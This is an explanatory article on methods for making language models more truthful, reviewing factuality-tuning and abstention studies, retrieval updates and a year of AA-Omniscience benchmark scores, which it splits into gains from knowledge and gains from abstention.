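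The right answer could still come first by luck or because it sounds more plausible. To measure this, the developer would repeat the ranking on questions whose answers the model can't have learned, such as questions about events after its training data ends. If the right answer comes first for a share *h* of the remaining errors and a share *c* of the unlearnable questions, the model holds the answer for roughly

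(*h* − *c*)/(1 − *c*)

of those errors. If *h* is 30% and *c* is 10%, the result is 22%.

The developer would then steer the model, or train it for honesty on unrelated questions, and count how many of those errors become correct answers and how many correct answers become errors. If this corrected nearly all of the 22% and introduced few new errors, the developer could rely on it for those facts and supply only the rest from outside. If it corrected few of them, it would be better to supply all the facts from outside, including those the model already holds.

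## Does a fix carry over to questions it was not built on?

Critics of patches say each one covers only the cases its developer had in mind. This is largely true of knowledge editing. An edit that changes a model's answer about Lionel Messi's club often leaves its answer about his league unchanged, and models tend not to use narrowly edited facts in other tasks. Steering has a similar weakness because the steering direction comes from a particular set of examples. The criticism applies less to search tools and agreement checks, which work in much the same way on any question.

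What a model learns from a new training objective may hold only for questions like those it was trained on. This limit matters more for an objective than for a patch to a single fact, because the objective is supposed to work in general.

### Training on biographies

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Beyond Under-Alignment* for factuality tuning, which trains a model to prefer the more accurate of two answers. They had Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B write several biographies of each famous person on a list, scored the biographies with FActScore, and paired those with different scores, which gave about 2,750 pairs per model. They then trained the models with DPO and four related algorithms that use different loss functions.

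They tested the results on new biographies and three other kinds of question:

- FAVA asks for long answers on open-ended topics, such as a company's industry and key people.
- FPQA has questions with false premises, such as why Einstein won the 1922 Nobel Prize in Physics. (He won the 1921 prize.)
- KUQA has short factual questions, such as which languages the actress Mila Kunis spoke as a child.

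The table gives the scores for Llama 3 8B, in percent.

| Training | Biographies | FAVA | FPQA | KUQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4 | 69.1 | 82.9 | 74.3 | 78.2 |
| DPO | 91.9 | 72.3 | 56.0 | 70.2 | 72.6 |
| IPO | 82.8 | 68.1 | 85.8 | 56.2 | 73.2 |
| KTO | 86.2 | 69.2 | 65.9 | 74.0 | 73.8 |
| CPO | 91.3 | 71.4 | 59.9 | 67.2 | 72.5 |
| RSO | 89.8 | 70.9 | 47.3 | 70.8 | 69.7 |

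Yuan and colleagues report a maximum drop of 8.47%, which is the percentage-point drop in the average with RSO. This understates the damage because the average includes the biographies, which improved. On false premises alone, RSO lowered the model's score by almost 36 points.

Llama 2 did better. Its average rose by about 4 to 5 points with every algorithm, mainly because its accuracy on false premises rose from 23% to between 34% and 44%. So biography training doesn't always make a model worse at spotting false premises. The most consistent result was on KUQA, where all ten trained models did worse than the originals. On FAVA, no model gained more than 4 points.

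### Too little change, or the wrong change?

Yuan and colleagues consider two explanations for why a fix might not carry over to new kinds of question. In under-alignment, training hardly changes how the model answers them. In over-alignment, the model learns features of the preferred biographies that are unrelated to accuracy. For example, it might respond to a question about Einstein's contributions with vague praise for his insights. Under-alignment calls for stronger training on facts, while over-alignment calls for different examples or a different way of learning from them.

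To tell the possible causes apart, the researchers had a trained model write an answer, then gave the original model the text before each token. They counted a token as shifted if the original model ranked it lower than the trained model did. For Llama 2, shifted tokens were almost three times as common in biographies as in FAVA answers. The researchers concluded that under-alignment was the main cause.

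That is a reasonable explanation for FAVA, where scores barely moved. It can't explain Llama 3's 36-point drop in accuracy on false premises, which requires a large change in the model's behaviour. The token comparison covered only Llama 2 on biographies and FAVA. The large drops look more like over-alignment. One possible cause is that writing biographies gives a model a lot of practice at answering requests but none at rejecting their premises.

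Their remedy, APEFT, adds training on single facts. ChatGPT splits the biographies into short statements, and the model judges several times whether each one is true. The researchers keep the statements that the model judges correctly only some of the time, and train it to prefer the right verdict to the wrong one. They mix about 2,000 of these verdict pairs with the biography pairs.

This raised the average for both models with all five algorithms. Yuan and colleagues report a mean gain of 3.45%, though the averages in their results work out at about 4.1 points. Three of the five Llama 3 models ended up above the original's 78.2%, with CPO the best at 81.9%. Much of the gain came from false premises, where CPO's score rose from 59.9% to 92.4%. This makes sense, since the extra pairs teach the model to judge whether a statement is true. But on FAVA, the extra pairs lowered Llama 3's score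 with every algorithm, so learning to judge statements didn't help it write long answers accurately. (Llama 2's FAVA scores rose.)

Adding more biography pairs soon stopped improving Llama 2's scores on biographies and FAVA, and it sharply reduced the model's accuracy on KUQA.

### Training on the right sentences

*Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different flaw in DPO, which also rewards false sentences in a preferred answer and penalises true sentences in a rejected one. Mask-DPO uses a second model, ANAH-v2, to label each sentence as true or false, then ignores these two kinds of sentence in training.

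| Sentence | Answer | True? | DPO | Mask-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Napoleon was born in Corsica. | Preferred | Yes | Raises probability | Raises probability |
| He became emperor in 1804. | Preferred | Yes | Raises probability | Raises probability |
| He was born in 1768. | Preferred | No | Raises probability | Ignores |
| He lost at Waterloo. | Rejected | Yes | Lowers probability | Ignores |
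| He died in Paris. | Rejected | No | Lowers probability | Lowers probability |

The loss has the same form as before, but each sum covers only some of the sentences:

loss = −ln sigmoid(β[Σ ln *r*(true sentences, preferred answer) − Σ ln *r*(false sentences, rejected answer)])

Here *r* is the sentence's probability now divided by its probability before training, given the text that precedes it.

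Gu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 8,046 questions about 2,682 topics and tested it on 177 questions about other topics. The share of sentences that ANAH-v2 classified as correct rose from 49.2% to 77.5%, compared with 68.4% for DPO without the mask. ANAH-v2 had also labelled the training data, so the model may have learned some of ANAH-v2's quirks. FActScore, an independent check, showed a smaller improvement on the same questions, from 19.4% to 25.6%.

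On the out-of-distribution test of 183 biographies, FActScore rose from 30.3% to 39.4%. The model achieved this partly by stating fewer facts. Wrong facts per biography fell from 31.6 to 15.2, and correct ones from 16.8 to 12.2. An earlier factuality-tuning method reached 38.0% with 15.9 correct facts per biography, so the mask may contribute little outside the training domain.

The more useful finding comes from Gu and colleagues, who compared training on fewer topics with training on fewer questions per topic. The scores are ANAH-v2's, in percent.

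| Training questions | Fewer topics, three questions each | All 2,682 topics, fewer questions each |
|---|---|---|
| 2,682 | 65.0 | 69.0 |
| 5,364 | 71.6 | 73.0 |
| 8,046 (the full set) | 77.5 | 77.5 |

Gu and colleagues found that covering more topics with the same number of questions gave better results. This may help explain why Yuan and colleagues' models, which were trained only on biographies, did so badly elsewhere. It also fits the finding that varied documents make an implanted fact more usable. But Gu and colleagues measured the effect of topics only on their in-domain test, so their result isn't direct evidence about new kinds of question.

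They suggest that models hallucinate by confusing neighbouring topics, and that training on one topic also helps models tell its neighbours apart. To test this, they split the training topics by their closeness to the test topics in Llama's own internal representation. Training on the near group raised the score from 49.2% to 73.4%, and training on the far group raised it to 68.9%. When they measured distance with other models' representations, the difference between the groups was less than one point. Closeness in Llama's representation therefore matters, but training on the far group still produced most of the improvement.

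### Does abstaining carry over?

Abstention training might be more likely to generalise, because "I don't know" is the same answer on every subject. For *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models on TimeQA, a set of questions about who held a role or relationship at a given time. Some of the questions have no answer, such as who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967, after her divorce. They then tested the models on three datasets that aren't about time. The table gives the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained, after training on the easier half of TimeQA.

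| Model | Training | HellaSwag | MMLU | SQuAD v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None | 2.9 | 7.1 | 12.6 |
| 7B | Supervised | 13.8 | 17.4 | 69.4 |
| 1.5B | None | 15.0 | 7.5 | 82.7 |
| 1.5B | Supervised | 17.9 | 11.7 | 68.7 |
| 1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 2.1 | 3.3 | 0.7 |

Supervised training helped the larger model most on SQuAD v2, which, like TimeQA, consists of questions about supplied passages. Part of the gain came from the model abstaining more often in general, since it also refused 330 answerable SQuAD questions, up from 19.

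Reinforcement learning almost eliminated abstention, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that the ability to abstain is hard to generalise. The reward could be just as much a cause. A correct answer earned up to 2 points, a correct abstention 1 and an error 0, so guessing carried no penalty. Only 12.4% of the easier training questions were unanswerable. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, the model abstained on every question.

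Other tests are more encouraging, particularly when the new task resembles the old one. *GRACE* (2026) trains models to answer from supplied text or abstain. Models trained on a different dataset scored an average of 2 points lower in accuracy than models trained on the target dataset. In *UniKnow* (2025), models with abstention training, except Qwen 2.5, kept most of their advantage on multi-step and biomedical questions. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) reports that a probe for deciding when to abandon a maths problem worked well when trained on either of two maths datasets and tested on the other. *Abstain-R1* (2026) claims that a 3-billion-parameter model's abstention skills carried over to questions about obscure facts, though the model rarely abstained on MMLU.

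A trained fix can carry over to new questions and still score lower than a simple prompt. In *You Only Pass Once* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model with a probe trained to abstain on one dataset scored 0.682 on HellaSwag. The same model without the probe scored 0.702 when its prompt offered abstention as a third option. In a related test, the probe's abstention score still ranked questions well, and the losses came from the answers and from the rule for turning scores into decisions. A developer might therefore be able to reuse the score on a new subject but need new examples to set the threshold.

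Agreement checks avoid some of this trouble because they need no training examples. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) compared them with trained methods on models that read text in images. Agreement between samples carried over to new datasets better than most of the trained methods. A probe trained on the most varied dataset did better than agreement by 1.8% in relative terms, another sign that varied training data helps.

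These tests use English datasets and mostly short answers, so they provide little evidence of whether a model that learns to abstain in English would also abstain in French, or would leave a doubtful date out of a biography. *AbstentionBench* (2025), the collection on which TIAR's gains varied widely between datasets, is also limited to English. It also warns that some models' post-training data includes examples similar to its questions, so those models may appear to generalise when they have practised on a similar task.

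### Replacing the store

For a model with an outside store, the equivalent test is to change the store's contents. *Atlas* (2022) did this with an 11-billion-parameter model that retrieves Wikipedia passages. The researchers fine-tuned it on questions with 2017 answers, using a 2017 copy of Wikipedia, then swapped in a 2020 copy without retraining. Accuracy on the 2020 answers rose to 53.1%, close to its accuracy on the 2017 answers, whereas a model without retrieval could not be updated without retraining.

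A new store also has to keep the facts people still need. *Still Fresh?* (2026) took questions from 2023 and 2024 about LangChain, a programming toolkit, and split their answers into key facts. A 2025 copy of the documentation still supported all but one of these facts. This doesn't show that a model would use the documentation correctly.

Average accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. Ning and Li (2026), in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, gave DeepSeek V4 Flash a collection of web pages, then made the collection seven times as large. The model answered each of 400 questions twice with each collection, because its answers vary even when nothing has changed. The share of answers that exactly matched the reference answers fell by only 1.5 percentage points. But on 40 questions, the model gave one answer both times with the small collection and a different answer both times with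 the large one. For example, when asked to name Darth Vader's Star Destroyer, it changed its answer from *Devastator* to *Executor*.

Some changes were improvements, and others involved ambiguous questions. On a second set of 200 questions, only five answers changed in this way. The web collection was also a poor source for these questions, since the model did better without it. Still, a developer who checked only the average would have missed nearly all of this.

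LMLM's lookups have passed a narrower test. Zhao and colleagues deleted entries from the database and disconnected it, but they did not replace it with another. A new database might use different names for the same relations, and the model's queries would then have to match labels it never saw in training.

### The evidence side by side

| Family | Transfer tested | Models | Result | Not covered by these tests |
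|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight editing | From an edited fact to its consequences | Mostly open models of 8 billion parameters or fewer | Mostly poor | Leading commercial models |
| Steering and contrastive decoding | From truthfulness tests to following supplied facts | Llama 2 7B and 13B | Every method did harm | Long answers with citations |
| Factuality tuning | From biographies to other questions, and from many topics to biographies | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B | Small gains, with large losses on some short questions | Other languages, larger models |
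| Abstention training | From one dataset to another | Mostly 1.5 to 8 billion parameters | From a 2-point loss to almost no abstention | Other languages, long answers |
| Agreement checks | From one set of images to another | Vision-language models | Better than most trained methods | Text-only models |
| Retrieval | To a newer or larger store | Atlas 11B, DeepSeek V4 | Facts update, but some other answers change | Other languages, long answers |
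| Built-in lookups | To a database with entries deleted | A 1-billion-parameter Llama | Deleted facts disappear and the rest remain | A different database |

The table can't rank the families, because the tests differ in their models, questions and scores.

### A fair comparison

A fair experiment would have to start before pretraining, because that is when researchers would change the architecture. They could train an ordinary model and a model with lookups on the same text, each with a billion parameters. Annotating the text for lookups takes computing power, so the ordinary model should get extra training that uses the same amount. Researchers would then patch some copies of the ordinary model and train others with a new objective.

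Every version would use the same 10,000 questions about history, geography and film, with answers and sources, and the same computing budget for post-training. For the patches, the researchers would edit the facts the model gets wrong, find a steering direction, and set a threshold for an agreement check. For the new objective, they would reward correct answers and penalise errors. They would train the lookup model to query its database and to abstain when a query fails.

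The lookup model has an advantage because its database contains answers. The researchers should therefore test every version with and without search over the same facts. Otherwise, a higher score for the lookup model might show only that access to the answers helps.

They would then use six held-out sets:

1. New questions about history, geography and film.
2. Questions about medicine and law.
3. Questions with false premises or no answer.
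4. Requests for biographies and other long answers.
5. Questions in a second language that was part of pretraining but not of the fix.
6. Questions whose answers change when a newer store replaces the old one.

The researchers would have to choose every threshold and steering strength before looking at these sets. A judge not used in training should grade the answers. Repeating the training several times and asking each question at least twice would show how much of a difference is due to chance.

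For short answers, the score could be the percentage correct minus *L* times the percentage wrong, with *L* set to 1 and then to 3. The carry-over of a fix would be

carry-over = gain on a held-out set / gain on the first set

Suppose a model starts with 40% right and 50% wrong on both history and medicine, which gives a score of −10 with *L* = 1. After training on history questions, it gets 38% right and 18% wrong on new history questions, so its score rises 30 points to 20. On medicine, it gets 37% right and 38% wrong, so its score rises 9 points to −1. The carry-over is 9/30, or 0.3. Researchers should also report both gains, because the ratio means little when the history gain is tiny. For long answers, they should count correct and incorrect claims separately, since Mask-DPO reduced both.

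Edits would probably have a carry-over near zero, but that wouldn't make them a worse way to correct single facts. A reward for abstaining would need a high carry-over on medicine and false premises to support the claim that it teaches a general habit. If the ordinary model with search did as well as the lookup model on all six sets, the main remaining argument for the new architecture would be that its facts are easier to inspect and delete.

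## What has made deployed models more truthful?

Without such an experiment, the best evidence about deployed models comes from tests that outsiders repeat on each new release. One of the most useful is AA-Omniscience, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025. It counts errors separately from abstentions, so it helps show whether a newer model knows more or just guesses less.

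### What the scores mean

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, science and the humanities. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed those that were ambiguous or too easy for leading models. Each question has a short, exact answer, such as 24.8 million Btu per short ton for the energy content of coal coke.

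The models can't search, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident. Another model then marks each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. On the coal question, 25 is partially correct and 28.0 is incorrect. The two main measures are

net score = % correct − % incorrect

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

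The hallucination rate is therefore the share of errors among all the answers that weren't correct. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 54% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 88%, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Since 88% of the remaining 46% is about 40%, about four in ten of all its answers were false, and its net score was about 13. (The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* gives its accuracy as 53%, but that would make the net score about 12.)

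A very small model can have a very low hallucination rate. In September 2026, the lowest rate on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. A model that got 5 of 1,000 questions right and 10 wrong, and abstained on the other 985, would have a hallucination rate of 10/995, or 1%, but it would be almost useless, and its net score would be −0.5. A program that always abstained would have a hallucination rate of 0%, and its net score of 0 would have ranked fourth among the 36 models in the original paper.

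### A year of scores

The table shows the highest net score at five points in time. The accuracy figures for the two later Gemini models follow from their net scores and hallucination rates. The limits for GPT-6 Astra follow from its absence from the top three for accuracy.

| Date | Questions | Leading model | Net score | Correct (%) | Hallucination rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, November 2025 | Original | Claude Opus 4.1 | 4.8 | 36 | 48 |
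| Later in November 2025 | Original | Gemini 3 Pro | 13 | 54 | 88 |
| April 2026 | Original | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 33 | 55 | 50 |
| September 2026 | Original | GPT-6 Astra | 44 | 65 or less | About 60 or less |
| Start of November 2026 | Version 1.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | 59 | 11 |

The last two rows aren't directly comparable. In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy or were public, added new ones and revised faulty ones (*Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5*, 2026). The new version has 3,000 private questions. Most models score lower on it, though Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 43 to 46. A change to the grading in August had already raised scores slightly.

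Even so, Carbon's lead looks real. Fable 5.1 was one point behind the leader on the old questions but is eight points behind Carbon on the new ones, with only Claude Opus 5.5, at 48, between them. Memorised answers probably explain little of the year's progress either. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* shows an average difference of only 0.2 points between public and private questions across 86 models.

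Press reports disagree about how often Carbon hallucinates. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, calls Carbon's rate the lowest among models that get at least 45% of the questions right. But Artificial Analysis gives 11% for Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, which Google announced four weeks before Carbon. Franzen (2026), in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*, also reports a higher rate for Carbon than for Argon. Voss's description fits Argon, so the article probably attributed Argon's rate to Carbon. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, which confuses the hallucination rate with the net score.

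### Knowing more or guessing less

A model can raise its net score by getting more questions right or by turning errors into abstentions. If *A* is accuracy and *H* is the hallucination rate, both as fractions, the net score is

*A* − *H*(1 − *A*)

(multiplied by 100), and the difference between two models splits exactly into two parts:

change = (1 + average *H*) × change in *A* − (1 − average *A*) × change in *H*

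The first part measures the gain from knowledge, and the second measures the gain from abstention. From Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, accuracy rose by 1 point and the hallucination rate fell by 38 points. The gain from knowledge was therefore about 2 points (1.69 × 1), and the gain from abstention was about 17 points (0.455 × 38).

| Models compared | Correct (%) | Hallucination rate (%) | Change in net score | From knowledge | From abstention |
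|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 | 39 → 57 | 81 → 86 | +30 | +33 | −3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 to 4.7 | 36 → 46 | 48 → 36 | +21 | +14 | +7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro | 54 → 55 | 88 → 50 | +19 | +2 | +17 |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made their models more truthful in different ways. OpenAI's gain came entirely from getting more questions right. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* similarly attributes the 14-point gain from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 mostly to better recall. Google's gain came almost entirely from abstaining. Artificial Analysis later listed Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy as 56%, so its successor may have been no more accurate. Anthropic's models improved in both accuracy and abstention.

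Yona and colleagues claim that most progress on factual questions comes from adding facts. Their claim therefore fits OpenAI's models well, but not the change from Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro.

The step from Argon to Carbon went the other way. Argon's net score is at most 46, the third-place score, so with a hallucination rate of 4% it got at most about 48% of the questions right, while Carbon got about 59% right. For every 100 questions, Carbon gives at least ten more correct answers than Argon and two to three more wrong ones. Most people would probably accept that trade, but a hospital might not. If each wrong answer took off nine points instead of one, Carbon would score about 18 and Argon about 28, assuming Argon gets 47% right.

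The split is imperfect because it counts a lucky guess as knowledge, so a model that guesses more will also seem to know more. The hallucination rate also leaves out the questions a model got right, so it covers different questions for each model. As a model learns more, the remaining questions may be harder or more obscure, and Fan and colleagues found that models tend to guess about obscure but real subjects.

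A lower rate may also partly mean that a model more closely follows the prompt's instruction that abstaining is better than being wrong. Kalai and colleagues found on SimpleQA that just stating the penalty for errors can raise a model's score. People rarely include such an instruction when they ask a chatbot a question.

### Outside the test

AA-Omniscience also leaves out web search, which many deployed systems use. Some of the clearest evidence for improved truthfulness comes from search, because researchers can switch it on and off without changing the model. On HalluHard, search halved Claude Opus 4.5's rate of unsupported claims.

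Developers' own figures come closer to everyday use, but they are harder to check. OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 on conversations in which users had reported factual errors. *GPT-5.5 на вершине рейтинга ИИ* (bb.lv, 2026) reports that individual claims were correct 23% more often, but factual errors in answers fell by only 3%. The difference may be because GPT-5.5 makes more claims per answer, which gives it more chances to make an error. OpenAI warns that these conversations don't represent its ordinary traffic.

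Shorter answers aren't necessarily more accurate, though. OpenAI's update to GPT-6 Luna on 29 October 2026 reportedly shortened the model's answers but raised its factual error rates on all six measures.

Google says that Carbon makes about half as many unsupported claims as Argon in internal tests, according to Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier*. This could be true even though Carbon has a higher hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience. Google also describes Carbon as better at retrieving relevant sources and pointing out discrepancies to the user, and neither skill helps when the model has to answer from memory.

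Counts of real incidents are even harder to interpret. Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving citations invented by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. Models' scores on AA-Omniscience rose during much of that year. The count also depends on how many lawyers use AI, whether they check the citations and how often judges notice invented ones, so the increase isn't evidence that models invent references more often.

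### Who gets the credit?

None of these scores shows what the developers changed. Franzen notes that Google published no technical report with Carbon and did not disclose its number of parameters. Argon's documentation is much longer but describes the training only in general terms, such as data filtering, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In *Gemini 4 Argon: The Model and Safety Cards*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Google says hallucination rates fell by more than two-thirds. He also complains that Google switches between two older models as the baseline, so that Argon always wins.

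Even a developer who knows every change can't simply add up the effects. Suppose new training data raises accuracy from 40% to 60%, and new rewards lower the hallucination rate from 80% to 20%. Four versions of the model would have these net scores:

| | Old rewards | New rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | −8 | 28 |
| New data | 28 | 52 |

Either change alone adds 36 points, but together they add 60 rather than 72, because a model that knows more has fewer questions on which abstaining can help. Whichever change the developer makes first therefore seems to be worth 36 points, and the second 24. The effects of real changes are even harder to separate, because new rewards can also affect accuracy, as TruthRL's did.

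To fill in such a table, a developer would have to train a version of the model for each cell, or 32 versions for five changes. Pretraining a leading model even twice is expensive, and a company gains little by telling its competitors which change worked.

Indirect evidence suggests that larger models and more training data probably caused the gains in knowledge. Artificial Analysis found that accuracy on its test rises strongly with a model's size, but that the hallucination rate does not follow size in the same way. At the benchmark's launch, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) showed that the small, inexpensive Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate of any model tested, although it got only 16% of the questions right. Grok 4, which Elon Musk had said had 3 trillion parameters, was among the most accurate. This is awkward for all three strategies because increasing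 model size and training data requires no patch, new architecture or new objective.

Post-training is the most likely cause of the gains in abstention, since model size doesn't explain them and the test doesn't allow search. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes honesty and fewer hallucinations as core training objectives for that model. The model did better than earlier Claude models on nearly every measure of honesty. This is consistent with the case for rewarding truth directly, but Anthropic compared whole models that differ in many other ways. A hidden check that withholds doubtful answers could produce the same scores.

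Some leaderboard entries may combine answers from more than one model. Artificial Analysis labels its entry for Claude Fable 5 with "Opus 4.8 Fallback", which suggests the older model answers some questions.

Benchmarks have also begun to give developers a reason to care about abstention. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* bases 10% of the company's overall ranking on accuracy on AA-Omniscience and another 5% on a low hallucination rate. Kalai and colleagues argued that leaderboards should stop rewarding guesses, and this weighting does so to some extent. The ranking can't show whether the new scoring caused any of the improvement, since developers may have been working on abstention anyway.

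Most of the available ablations, which change one component and leave the rest alone, test tools and settings that a user can switch. The clearest example is OpenAI's FActScore results for GPT-5-thinking with and without browsing. Artificial Analysis also tests the same model with different amounts of reasoning. GPT-5.5 got 57% of the original questions right at its highest setting and 56% at the next one down, while GPT-6 Astra's net score was 43 at a higher setting and 44 at a lower one. Reasoning beyond an already high level seems to add very little, though these comparisons don't show how the models would do without reasoning.

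Comparable tests of training changes come mainly from academic work on small open models. In the TruthRL experiments, changing only the reward removed most of Llama's errors when it answered from memory. This is good evidence that changing the reward can produce a drop in errors like the one between Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, though only Google knows whether a reward change caused that drop.
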